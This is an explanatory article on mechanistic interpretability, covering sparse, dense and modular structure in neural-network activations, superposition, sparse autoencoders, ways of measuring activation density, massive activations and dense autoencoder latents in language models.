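# Sparse and modular structure in neural activations when most dimensions are widely active

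## What do sparse, dense and modular mean for a network's activations?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. This list is the layer's activation vector, and each position in it is a dimension. In a language model, every layer computes such a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the text. Some dimensions, mainly neurons, are built into the architecture and are called the network's units.

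Developers choose a network's training process, which produces the network's inner workings without anyone designing what the units do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a trained network computes its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes their usual first step as splitting the network into parts simple enough to study one by one.

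Researchers hope that these parts will be sparse, so that only a few are active on any one input, or modular, so that separate parts serve separate functions. A function is any job the network performs, such as parsing grammar or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. But researchers often find that many dimensions are dense, meaning they are active on much of the input and on most tasks. How much this undermines the hope depends on what sparse and modular mean, and people often use the two words interchangeably.

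### Units, directions and features

A network's individual units are mostly poor candidates for its parts, because one unit can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, when a cell responds to several task variables or to their combinations.

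One can instead measure activity along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, say 0.7 of one neuron plus 0.7 of another. The activity along a direction is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by its weight. Most current work assumes that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this view in detail. It fits a lot of evidence, but Sharkey and colleagues cite models in which some features do not follow it, and the field still has no agreed definition of a feature.

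A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues showed with small artificial networks that a network can store more than *m* features if their directions overlap, which they called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is present. Sparse features interfere less because they seldom occur together.

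*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. One feature raises its value by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. A decoder that assigns positive values to one feature and negative values to the other is right except when both occur at once and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, they cancel on one input in ten thousand. A linear decoder does much worse, never explaining more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

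If a network represents sparse features in superposition, we should expect its units to be densely active, because each unit takes part in many features. Suppose a unit takes part in 200 features, each present independently on 1% of inputs. Ignoring cancellations and thresholds, the unit is active whenever at least one of these features is present, which happens on 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of inputs.

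To recover the directions, most researchers use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that they train on the activations of the larger one. Its encoder takes an activation vector *h* and computes a long list *z* of numbers called latents, most of which should be zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each latent and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

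Here *U* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are fixed offsets, and the columns of *D* are the directions. ReLU is a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the real one. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for fewer and weaker latent activations. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

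The latents are sparse because the training objective rewards sparsity, so their sparsity alone is weak evidence about the network. It therefore helps to keep "latent" for an entry in the dictionary and "feature" for something the network represents, because a latent may not match a feature. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that, despite the sparsity penalty, several studies have found dense latents, which fire on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens.

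### Three claims that sound alike

A network has a sparse code if few of its dimensions are active on any one input. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) defines the sparseness of a code of on-off neurons as the average fraction that are on. This fraction ranges from near zero to about a half, because if more than half the neurons are on, swapping on and off throughout the code loses no information. Codes at the low end are local, with a separate neuron or small group of neurons for each item, while codes at the high end are dense, with the whole population jointly representing each item. With *N* on-off neurons, a dense code can distinguish 2ᴺ items, but a local code can distinguish only *N*.

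A network is modular at the unit level when different functions rely on different sets of units, however many of those units are active at once.

Functional modularity means that a researcher can disrupt one function and leave another intact, and vice versa. Researchers test for it with ablation. They replace the value of a unit or a direction, for instance with zero or its average, and check what the network can no longer do. If one ablation harms only function A and another harms only function B, the pair forms a double dissociation, which Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call neuroscience's gold standard for modularity. A researcher can ablate either a set of units or a subspace, which is made of one or more directions that can each involve every unit in the layer.

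A code can be sparse without being modular in either sense. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the sparsest possible code, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the shared neuron. Because A and B then produce the same activation, ablating any unit or direction in that layer cannot remove one without also removing the other.

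A network can be modular without being sparse. For example, a network might steer a vehicle with units 1 to 50 and control its speed with units 51 to 100, with all 100 units active at every moment. Its activations would not be sparse, but silencing units 1 to 50 would destroy the steering and leave the speed control intact, and silencing the other 50 would do the opposite.

Whether a code is sparse also depends on what counts as a single input. Foldiak and Endres point out that a scene may contain several unrelated objects, each with a sparse code, while the code for the whole scene is much denser.

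### The same code on different axes

In the vehicle example the modules line up with the units, but they don't have to. Suppose a layer has two units, and function A produces the activation vector (3, 0) while function B produces (0, 3), so each function has its own unit. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes A's to about (2.1, 2.1) and B's to about (−2.1, 2.1). Both functions now activate both units equally strongly, and a researcher who measured only the size of each unit's activity would report that the functions share the units completely.

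Yet the functions are as separate as before. Both vectors still have length 3 and are still at right angles, and rotating them 45 degrees the other way restores the original code exactly. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition. Two features at right angles in two dimensions do not overlap, even when each neuron responds to both.

Ablation brings out the difference. The table gives what remains of each function's vector in the rotated code.

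| Ablated part | What remains of A | What remains of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.1, 2.1) | (−2.1, 2.1) |
| Unit 1 | (0, 2.1) | (0, 2.1) |
| Unit 2 | (2.1, 0) | (−2.1, 0) |
| A's direction, (0.7, 0.7) | (0, 0) | (−2.1, 2.1) |
| B's direction, (−0.7, 0.7) | (2.1, 2.1) | (0, 0) |

Zeroing either unit damages both functions, and zeroing unit 1 makes their vectors identical. Zeroing either direction instead damages one function and leaves the other intact, so the two results together form a double dissociation. Saha and colleagues describe such modules as "rotated off the coordinate axes".

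Rotating the code can also reduce the number of active units. If both functions run at once, the original code has two active units, (3, 3), and the rotated code has one, (0, 4.2). So the number of active dimensions depends on the axes as well as on the activity. More generally, Foldiak and Endres note that an invertible linear transformation keeps everything a linear readout could get from a code, but may greatly change the code's sparseness. They mention a proposal to define a code's sparseness as the highest value that any such transformation can reach.

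The example makes the case for hidden modules look stronger than it is. Some linear map will separate any two vectors that do not lie on the same line through the origin, so a search with only two vectors will almost always succeed. In a trained network, each function produces a cloud of vectors over many inputs, and there may be no linear map that separates one cloud from the other. Saha and colleagues grade modularity by how wide a range of maps the search allows, from reordering the units to a bounded linear transformation.

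### Why the units still matter

For some vectors, the units are an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input. If you apply a random invertible map to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that read them, you get a model that behaves identically but has completely different dimensions. They call the axes of such a space a non-privileged basis.

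A layer of neurons is different, because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. In the example, a ReLU leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3) unchanged but turns the rotated pair into (2.1, 2.1) and (0, 2.1). These are 45 degrees apart instead of 90, and rotating them back no longer restores the original code. The nonlinearity therefore makes the axes it acts along special, and Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis.

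*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether the activation function causes activations to cluster around particular directions. Bird trained small autoencoders on images and applied the activation function along directions other than the neurons, for instance along 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions or their opposites, rather than around the neurons. Bird left out normalisation and regularisation so that only the activation function could favour particular directions. This makes the cause fairly clear in these small networks, but the result is weaker evidence about large networks, where several such influences may compete.

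*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that randomly rotating a layer's basis raises the network's error about as much as leaving the layers up to that point untrained. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) instead examines image classifiers with no activation function on the rotated layer, scoring how well single units matched a list of visual concepts. Rotation did not lower the match, although these models had far fewer concept-matching units even before rotation.

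Even so, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learns to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. The product equals ¼[(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²], so the natural solution uses neurons that respond to the sum and to the difference. A researcher who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would see neurons that respond to both, even though the network has more neurons than features and no superposition. Some of the vectors that researchers study most don't have even this encouragement. One is the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It is a running total that each layer reads and adds to, and no activation function acts on its coordinates one by one. Normalisation or the optimiser may still favour certain axes, and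 Bird lists both as possible sources of a privileged basis.

### From busy dimensions to missing parts

Saha and colleagues distinguish the claim that single neurons are not specialised from the claim that a network's computation is not modular. They describe the view that networks have no modules as widespread, and think it confuses these two claims. People commonly argue that a network has no modular or sparse parts because most of its dimensions are active on most inputs or on most tasks.

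The implications of widespread activity depend on which dimensions were measured. If most units are widely active, the code is not sparse in those units. Unit-level modularity is also less likely, but still possible, because a unit may be active during a task that does not use it. Other directions could still carry sparse features or separable functions. Widely active SAE latents are harder to reconcile with sparse structure, because the latents were supposed to be the sparse parts. A rotation could hide modules, but a network with no separable parts would also have widely active units. Activity alone therefore cannot show whether a given network has hidden structure. Evidence for it has to come from ablations and from comparisons with data that lack the structure.

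Much of the practical case for interpretability depends on the answer. Bricken and colleagues hope that a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for a specific feature and change the network's behaviour predictably. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's main goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and editing those systems' internal mechanisms.

Reading a function requires only a direction that distinguishes it. In the rotated code, unit 2 is at 2.1 whether A or B is running, so a monitor on that unit cannot distinguish them, while a monitor on A's direction reads 3 for A and 0 for B. Editing a function also requires that the network use the direction and that removing it leave everything else intact. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. They accordingly rank the claim that a decoder can read a feature well below the claim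 that intervening on it changes behaviour through the expected pathway. If two functions share a subspace, and not merely some units, a monitor may still be able to distinguish them, but removing that subspace to disable one function will also damage the other.

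## How is it measured how often a dimension is active, and how many are?

Researchers measure how active a network's dimensions are by running the network on a sample of inputs and recording every dimension's value. This gives a table with one row per input (per token, in a language model) and one column per dimension. The common measures all summarise this table by column or by row, and some need a threshold to separate active values from inactive ones.

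### Counting by column and by row

The density of a dimension is the fraction of inputs on which its value lies further from zero than a threshold θ:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|x_i(t)| > \theta\,\big]$$

Here *T* is the number of inputs, *xᵢ(t)* is the value of dimension *i* on input *t*, and the last term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Counting along a row instead gives the number of active entries on one input, which researchers call L0:

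$$L_0(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|x_i(t)| > \theta\,\big]$$

Neuroscientists make the same distinction. A unit has high lifetime sparseness if it responds to few inputs, and a code has high population sparseness if few units respond to any one input.

The average L0 equals the sum of the densities, so if 100 units have an average L0 of 5, their average density is 5%. Very different networks can share these averages. Five units might be active on every input and the other 95 on none. Activity might instead be spread evenly, with each unit active on 5% of inputs and about five units active on each input. Or all 100 units might be active on the same 5% of inputs. The densities distinguish the first case from the other two, in which every unit has a density of 5%. To tell those two apart, you need the L0 of each input, which stays near 5 if activity is spread evenly and is either 0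 or 100 if the units are active together.

### Measures that need no threshold

Suppose a unit responds 10 to one input and 0.1 to each of nine others. Its density is 100% at a threshold of 0 and 10% at a threshold of 1. The Treves-Rolls measure, named after two neuroscientists, avoids the choice. It divides the square of the mean response by the mean of the squared responses:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t\right)^2}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t^2}$$

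The mean response is 1.09, and its square is about 1.19. The mean of the squared responses is about 10.01, so the measure is about 0.12. For an on-off unit, the measure equals the density, so the unit in the example is about as sparse as an on-off unit that is on for 12% of inputs. Applying the formula to the responses of many units to one input gives population sparseness instead.

The measure gives weak responses little weight, which is appropriate only if they also have little effect on the rest of the network. It also depends on the unit's resting level. Adding 1 to all ten responses raises the result from 0.12 to 0.33, although the unit still distinguishes the inputs equally well. The measure can also be misleading when values can be negative. If a dimension's positive and negative values roughly cancel, its mean and the measure are both near zero. This would suggest extreme sparseness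 even if the dimension were far from zero on every input. Taking absolute values first fixes this particular problem.

The participation ratio counts directions instead of units. It starts from the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together. The matrix's eigenvalues λ are the variances along its principal axes, and the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

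The participation ratio is *m* if *m* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It measures how many directions the activity spreads over, but it can't show whether the code is sparse on any particular axes, because rotating the code leaves it unchanged. For example, if each of 100 units responds to a different one of 100 equally common inputs, the code is as sparse as possible and the ratio is 99. If the 100 units instead all vary constantly and independently, with equal variance, the code is fully dense and the ratio is 100. A single highly variable direction can also make the ratio small even when activity spreads over many others. With 1,000 directions of variance 1 and one of variance 10,000, the ratio is only 1.2.

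### Why "active" has no natural threshold

Zero is an obvious threshold for counting a ReLU neuron as active, but coordinates of the residual stream have no such threshold. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B on C4, a large collection of web text, and collected the vectors entering the attention layers and the MLPs (the layers of neurons), as well as vectors inside both. The values always formed a single peak around zero. Those entering a layer roughly followed a normal distribution, while those inside had a sharper peak and longer tails.

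If the distribution of a coordinate's values has a single peak, no gap separates active from inactive values. If the values are normally distributed around zero, for example, 92% lie more than 0.1 standard deviations from zero, 32% more than one, and 5% more than two. A coordinate is usually called dense if it is active more than 10% of the time, so this one is dense at the first two thresholds and sparse at the third.

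Smooth activation functions cause a similar problem. Many current models use SiLU, which multiplies its input *x* by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An input of −1 gives −0.27 and an input of −5 gives −0.03. The output is exactly zero only when the input is, so if any nonzero output counts as active, practically every neuron is active on every token. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) add in *Sparsing Law* that counting only positive values as active would discard negative outputs that the model uses.

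A threshold on the absolute value avoids this, but the size of activations varies between layers and models. *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a threshold of 0.5 on the gate projection would remove half the neurons in most layers of LLaMA-3-8B. Removing half in Phi-3-3.8B takes a threshold of about 0.6, and a threshold of 1.1 would remove about 60% in the deeper layers of Mistral-7B. A single fixed threshold would therefore make some models look sparser than others partly because their activation values are smaller.

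Some researchers set a fixed share of entries to zero and measure how much worse the model performs. Liu and colleagues chose each threshold so that a given fraction of values fell below it. They report performance as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 5.87 with nothing removed to 5.94 with 25% of the entries set to zero, 6.21 with 40%, 6.67 with 50% and 9.06 with 65%. Only this loss of performance is a finding about the network, because the researchers chose the sparsity. Sparsity is also the researchers' choice in *SGA-Sparse* (2026), which keeps *k* of a layer's *n* neurons and defines sparsity as 1 − *k*/*n*.

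Other researchers choose how much damage to the network's output they will accept, then measure how many activation entries they can remove. This measures how many of the network's entries matter, not how many are active, so a neuron that fires weakly without affecting the output isn't counted.

### Neurons, from ReLU to gated layers

Early measurements could rely on exact zeros. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP, on C4 and counted a neuron as active if its output was above zero. Before training, about 50% of neurons were active on a token, as expected with random weights. After training, the average was 2.7%, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. In the image model ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k, the average was 6.3%. That model normally uses a smooth activation function, so they replaced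 it with ReLU to get exact zeros, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

These averages would also fit a network in which a few neurons are always active and the rest never are. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often each neuron in the first layer of a pretrained T5-Base was active across 409,600 tokens. A few neurons were active on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% were active on less than a tenth of them, and none was always inactive. About 200 of the 3,072 neurons were thus dense by the 0.1 convention. They also found that wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a larger number of them, so a wider network is sparser by percentage but not by count.

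Even with ReLU, a threshold of zero counts neurons that hardly matter. Luo and colleagues instead measured each neuron's contribution, the vector that it adds to the layer's output. They skipped every neuron whose contribution was shorter than some length ε and computed the relative error this caused:

$$\mathrm{CETT} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in D} n_i \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{i} n_i \right\rVert}$$

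Here *nᵢ* is the contribution of neuron *i*, and *D* is the set of skipped neurons. They adjusted ε in each layer so that all layers had the same error, and raised that error until the model's perplexity was 1% worse. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, 61% fewer neurons were active under this rule than under the zero threshold. In a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, about 6.5% of neurons were active under the same rule.

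Most current language models, however, have gated neurons with SiLU, a design called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. Each neuron computes two numbers from the layer's input *x* and multiplies them:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The first factor is the gate activation, the second is the up activation, and their product *h* is the intermediate activation, which goes on to the output. How active a neuron looks can depend on which of the three is measured. A neuron with a gate activation of 0.1 and an up activation of 5 passes on 0.5, while one with a gate activation of 2 and an up activation of 0.01 passes on 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5 on the gate activation, only the second neuron would count as active, even though it passes on less.

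Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured all three, as well as the layer's input. In each vector they kept just enough of the largest entries to make up a fraction *p* of the sum of all absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They tried a range of values of *p* and recorded the highest percentage of zeros at which a model kept at least 99% of its performance, averaged over nine tasks such as question answering and sentence completion. The table gives this percentage, which they call critical sparsity.

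| Model | Input | Gate | Up | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42 | 17 | 29 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29 | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 28 | 31 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51 | 53 | 42 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 60 | 68 | 57 | 84 |

More activations could be set to zero in the larger models, but even the plain Gemma 3 27B needed about 26% of its intermediate activations, or roughly 5,600 of the 21,504 neurons in each layer, compared with about 80 of 3,072 in T5-Base. This comparison is rough because the two counts follow different rules. But when Luo and colleagues applied the same rule to ReLU and SiLU models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU models were always sparser. The 3% figure from 2022 is therefore a poor estimate for the language models in use today.

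Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on sparsity, since a rule tailored to each layer might remove more activations. The figures also depend on the task. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, the critical sparsity of the intermediate activations was 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Szatkowski and colleagues also computed the effective rank, a measure related to the participation ratio. Gate and intermediate activations had similar effective ranks, even though the models could lose far fewer gate activations, so the number of directions the activations occupy does not show how many entries can be removed.

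Some models are also sparse by design. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each MLP layer consists of 128 smaller networks called experts, and the model uses only 8 of them on each token, so 94% are inactive whatever the model has learned. Within the experts, Szatkowski and colleagues found about as much sparsity as in ordinary models.

### Residual-stream coordinates and their outliers

The inputs in the table are coordinates of the residual stream after normalisation. The models without instruction tuning had to keep between 49% and 71% of them, so a large share of the coordinates matters on any one token. A few coordinates behave very differently from the rest.

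Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran several models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. They looked for residual-stream values with magnitudes above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B had such values in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The two largest averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. Coordinate 1415 has a density of at most 2 in 4,096, or 0.05%, with a threshold of 100, but its density would be close to 100% with a threshold of zero.

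They then changed these values in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero sent perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting the same number of mid-sized values to zero did not hurt performance. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts changed almost nothing. The model therefore needs these values, but they work like constants and carry little information about the text. Density does not capture this, because a dimension that is always at 5 counts as active on every input but carries no information about any of them.

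Models vary in how much they depend on these constants. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. Setting massive activations to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Replacing them with their averages left perplexity unchanged in both models. Massive activations also occur in image models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they appear in the early layers of vision transformers but build up gradually in ResNet18, an older design.

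Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early layers, which add them to the residual stream. They persist because later layers only add to the running total, until layers near the end cancel them with values of the opposite sign. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found the trigger in LLaMA-3.2-1B. On the first token, coordinate 894 of the input to the responsible layer was at 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. They then fed the layer random vectors. When coordinate 894 held the largest value, the layer produced massive activations of up to about 400. Giving the largest value to other coordinates did not have this effect, so a coordinate's size is also a poor guide to its influence.

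Researchers disagree about whether networks need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them, for instance by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for their answer. Massive activations reappeared inside that channel, which the paper presents as evidence that they serve a function. Both results can be true if the standard design makes massive activations useful but a different design can work without them.

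Other coordinates are large on many tokens instead of a few. Under one earlier definition, a coordinate is an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. LLaMA2-7B has 10 of these and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them has massive activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied similar outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models. These dimensions push the model towards predicting frequent words, but the other dimensions together can outweigh them when a different word is needed. Most of the last-layer outliers in Pythia-12B were not outliers in earlier layers, so they seem to be large because of their role in producing the output.

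A few outliers can distort a measure of sparsity. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of them at 2,600 and −1,500 and the rest averaging 0.2 in magnitude. Those two make up 83% of the sum of absolute values. Under a rule that keeps the largest entries until they reach 80% of the sum, only these two would be kept, and the vector would count as 99.95% sparse. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that massive activations explain some oddly high sparsity figures in the gates of Gemma 3 27B. A random rotation would spread the two large values over all 4,096 coordinates, giving each coordinate a typical magnitude of about 47. About 90% of the coordinates would then be above the threshold of 6, although the vector would contain the same information.

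### Latents of sparse autoencoders

SAE latents are exactly zero when inactive, so the active ones are easy to count. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mainly uses Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. It takes each latent's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. For SAEs the researchers trained themselves, they counted activations across 100 million tokens of C4. Densities vary widely. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, latents that promote or suppress words with a particular first letter were active on 11% to 16% of tokens, while some latents tied to a particular pair of first letters were active on only 0.6%.

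Some latents never seem to fire. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead under this rule, so the number of dead latents depends on the length of the sample. Up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died without countermeasures, but only 7% were dead when they used countermeasures in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

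All of these figures also depend on the SAE's training. Raising the penalty weight λ lowers L0 without changing the network. The SAEs in Gemma Scope also learn a threshold for each latent and set anything below it to zero, so what counts as active depends on training. Gao and colleagues kept only the *k* largest latents on each token, which fixes L0 at *k* and, with *n* latents, the average density at *k*/*n*. One of their SAEs for GPT-2 small had 2,048 latents with *k* = 512, so the average density was 25% and many latents were extremely dense. An SAE with 32,768 latents and *k* = 128 would have an average density of 0.4% on the same activations.

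A penalty can also target dense latents directly. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a sparse dictionary to the weights that turn a language model's last layer into predictions. Their penalty on each use of a dictionary entry grows with how often that entry is active. If a dictionary like this has few dense entries, the penalty may be the reason.

The reconstruction error at a given L0 is more informative about the network than L0 itself, since researchers can set L0 but cannot choose how much error remains. With *k* = 32, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error on larger models of the GPT-4 family. But a larger dictionary also lowers the error by itself. An SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct any vector perfectly from one latent, even if the activations had no structure. The part that an SAE fails to reconstruct can also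 matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

An SAE's designer can fix the average density but not how evenly firing is spread across the latents. With 32,768 latents and *k* = 128, the sparsity rule would be satisfied if every latent fired on 0.4% of tokens. It would also be satisfied if 20 latents fired on half of all tokens and the rest fired on slightly less than 0.4%. The average therefore doesn't explain why training would produce such an uneven split.

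## Are latents that fire on much of the text real features or faults of the method?

Training could leave an SAE with a few latents that fire on much of the text for either of two reasons. The network may represent some properties of the text on almost every token, so an accurate dictionary would need latents that fire often. Or these latents may be a side effect of SAE training, in which case they reveal little about the network and a better training method would remove them.

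In 2024, Gao and colleagues examined by hand the densest latents in many SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same few recurred, even in SAEs of different sizes. The densest fired on about 40% of tokens, with activations that grew stronger later in the text. The second fired on about 35%, with activations that grew weaker later in the text. The third fired on about 30%. It took a large value, usually between 14.6 and 14.8, only on the first token of a text, and much smaller values on other tokens. Because the texts were 64 tokens long, first tokens made up less than 2% of the total, so nearly all of this latent's firing was on tokens that did not fit its apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues attributed the small values to interference from other features. Another recurring latent, which fired on about 20% of tokens, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess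 moves, but they could see no pattern in its weaker activations.

Some of the densest latents were paired with another latent whose decoder direction was almost exactly opposite. The less dense latent in each pair never seemed to mean anything. Gao and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this was an optimisation failure in which the less dense latent serves only to cancel the denser one when the denser one fires by mistake.

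### Removing the subspace and training again

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes a more direct test on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained an SAE and found the subspace spanned by the directions of its dense latents (those with density above 0.1). They then removed the part of each activation vector that lay in this subspace and trained a second SAE on what was left. If SAE training produces dense latents from any data, the second SAE should have them too. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

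The second SAE learned far fewer dense latents than either of the others, and the researchers describe it as learning virtually none. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They also found that the number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training does not remove them. This second finding is weaker evidence than the first, because the number would also level off if the SAE were stuck in a bad solution.

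The comparison SAE shows that deleting directions does not always prevent dense latents. But it matched the number of latents, and latents that fire often usually carry more of the activations' variance than an equal number that fire rarely. Gao and colleagues had pointed out that an SAE with many active latents can do well by learning the directions of greatest variance. If the dense latents arose this way, removing those directions would remove them, whether or not the directions meant anything. Even then, the cause would lie in the activations, because they determine which directions vary most.

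Comparisons across layers give some independent evidence that dense latents are real features. The researchers measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by dense SAE latents at different layers of Gemma 2 2B. These subspaces nearly coincided within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, while subspaces spanned by randomly chosen ordinary latents were close to orthogonal for every pair of layers. If dense latents were accidents of training, we would not expect SAEs for different layers to place them in nearly the same subspace.

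However, a direction can be active on most tokens without representing any dense feature. Like the neuron that takes part in 200 rare features and is active on 87% of inputs, a direction that overlaps with many rare features will nearly always be active, because at least one of those features usually is. An SAE might give such a direction a dense latent, and removing the direction would remove the latent. The researchers suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, but they cannot yet tell them apart from truly dense features.

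### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

To find out how common opposite pairs were, the researchers gave each latent *i* an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here *e* is a latent's encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and *d* is its decoder direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If a latent's two cosines with its partner are −0.95 and −0.98, its score is their product, 0.93. Two near-copies of a latent would also score highly, because both cosines would be close to 1. But in practice scores came close to 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

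Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those with a density above 0.3. The trend also held in GPT-2 small and in SAEs of two designs. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also reports that the two latents of a pair never fire on the same token.

These pairs make sense if each one encodes a single variable that can be positive or negative. Suppose the activations along some direction are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A latent's value cannot be negative, so a single latent can only add positive multiples of its direction. The SAE could set its fixed offset to −1 and use one latent that ranges from 0 to 2. That latent would fire on almost every input and average 1. The SAE could instead leave the offset at 0 and use two latents with opposite directions, one for positive values and one for negative. Each would fire on half of the inputs, and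 their sum would average 0.5. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the latents' values, so it would be half as large for the pair.

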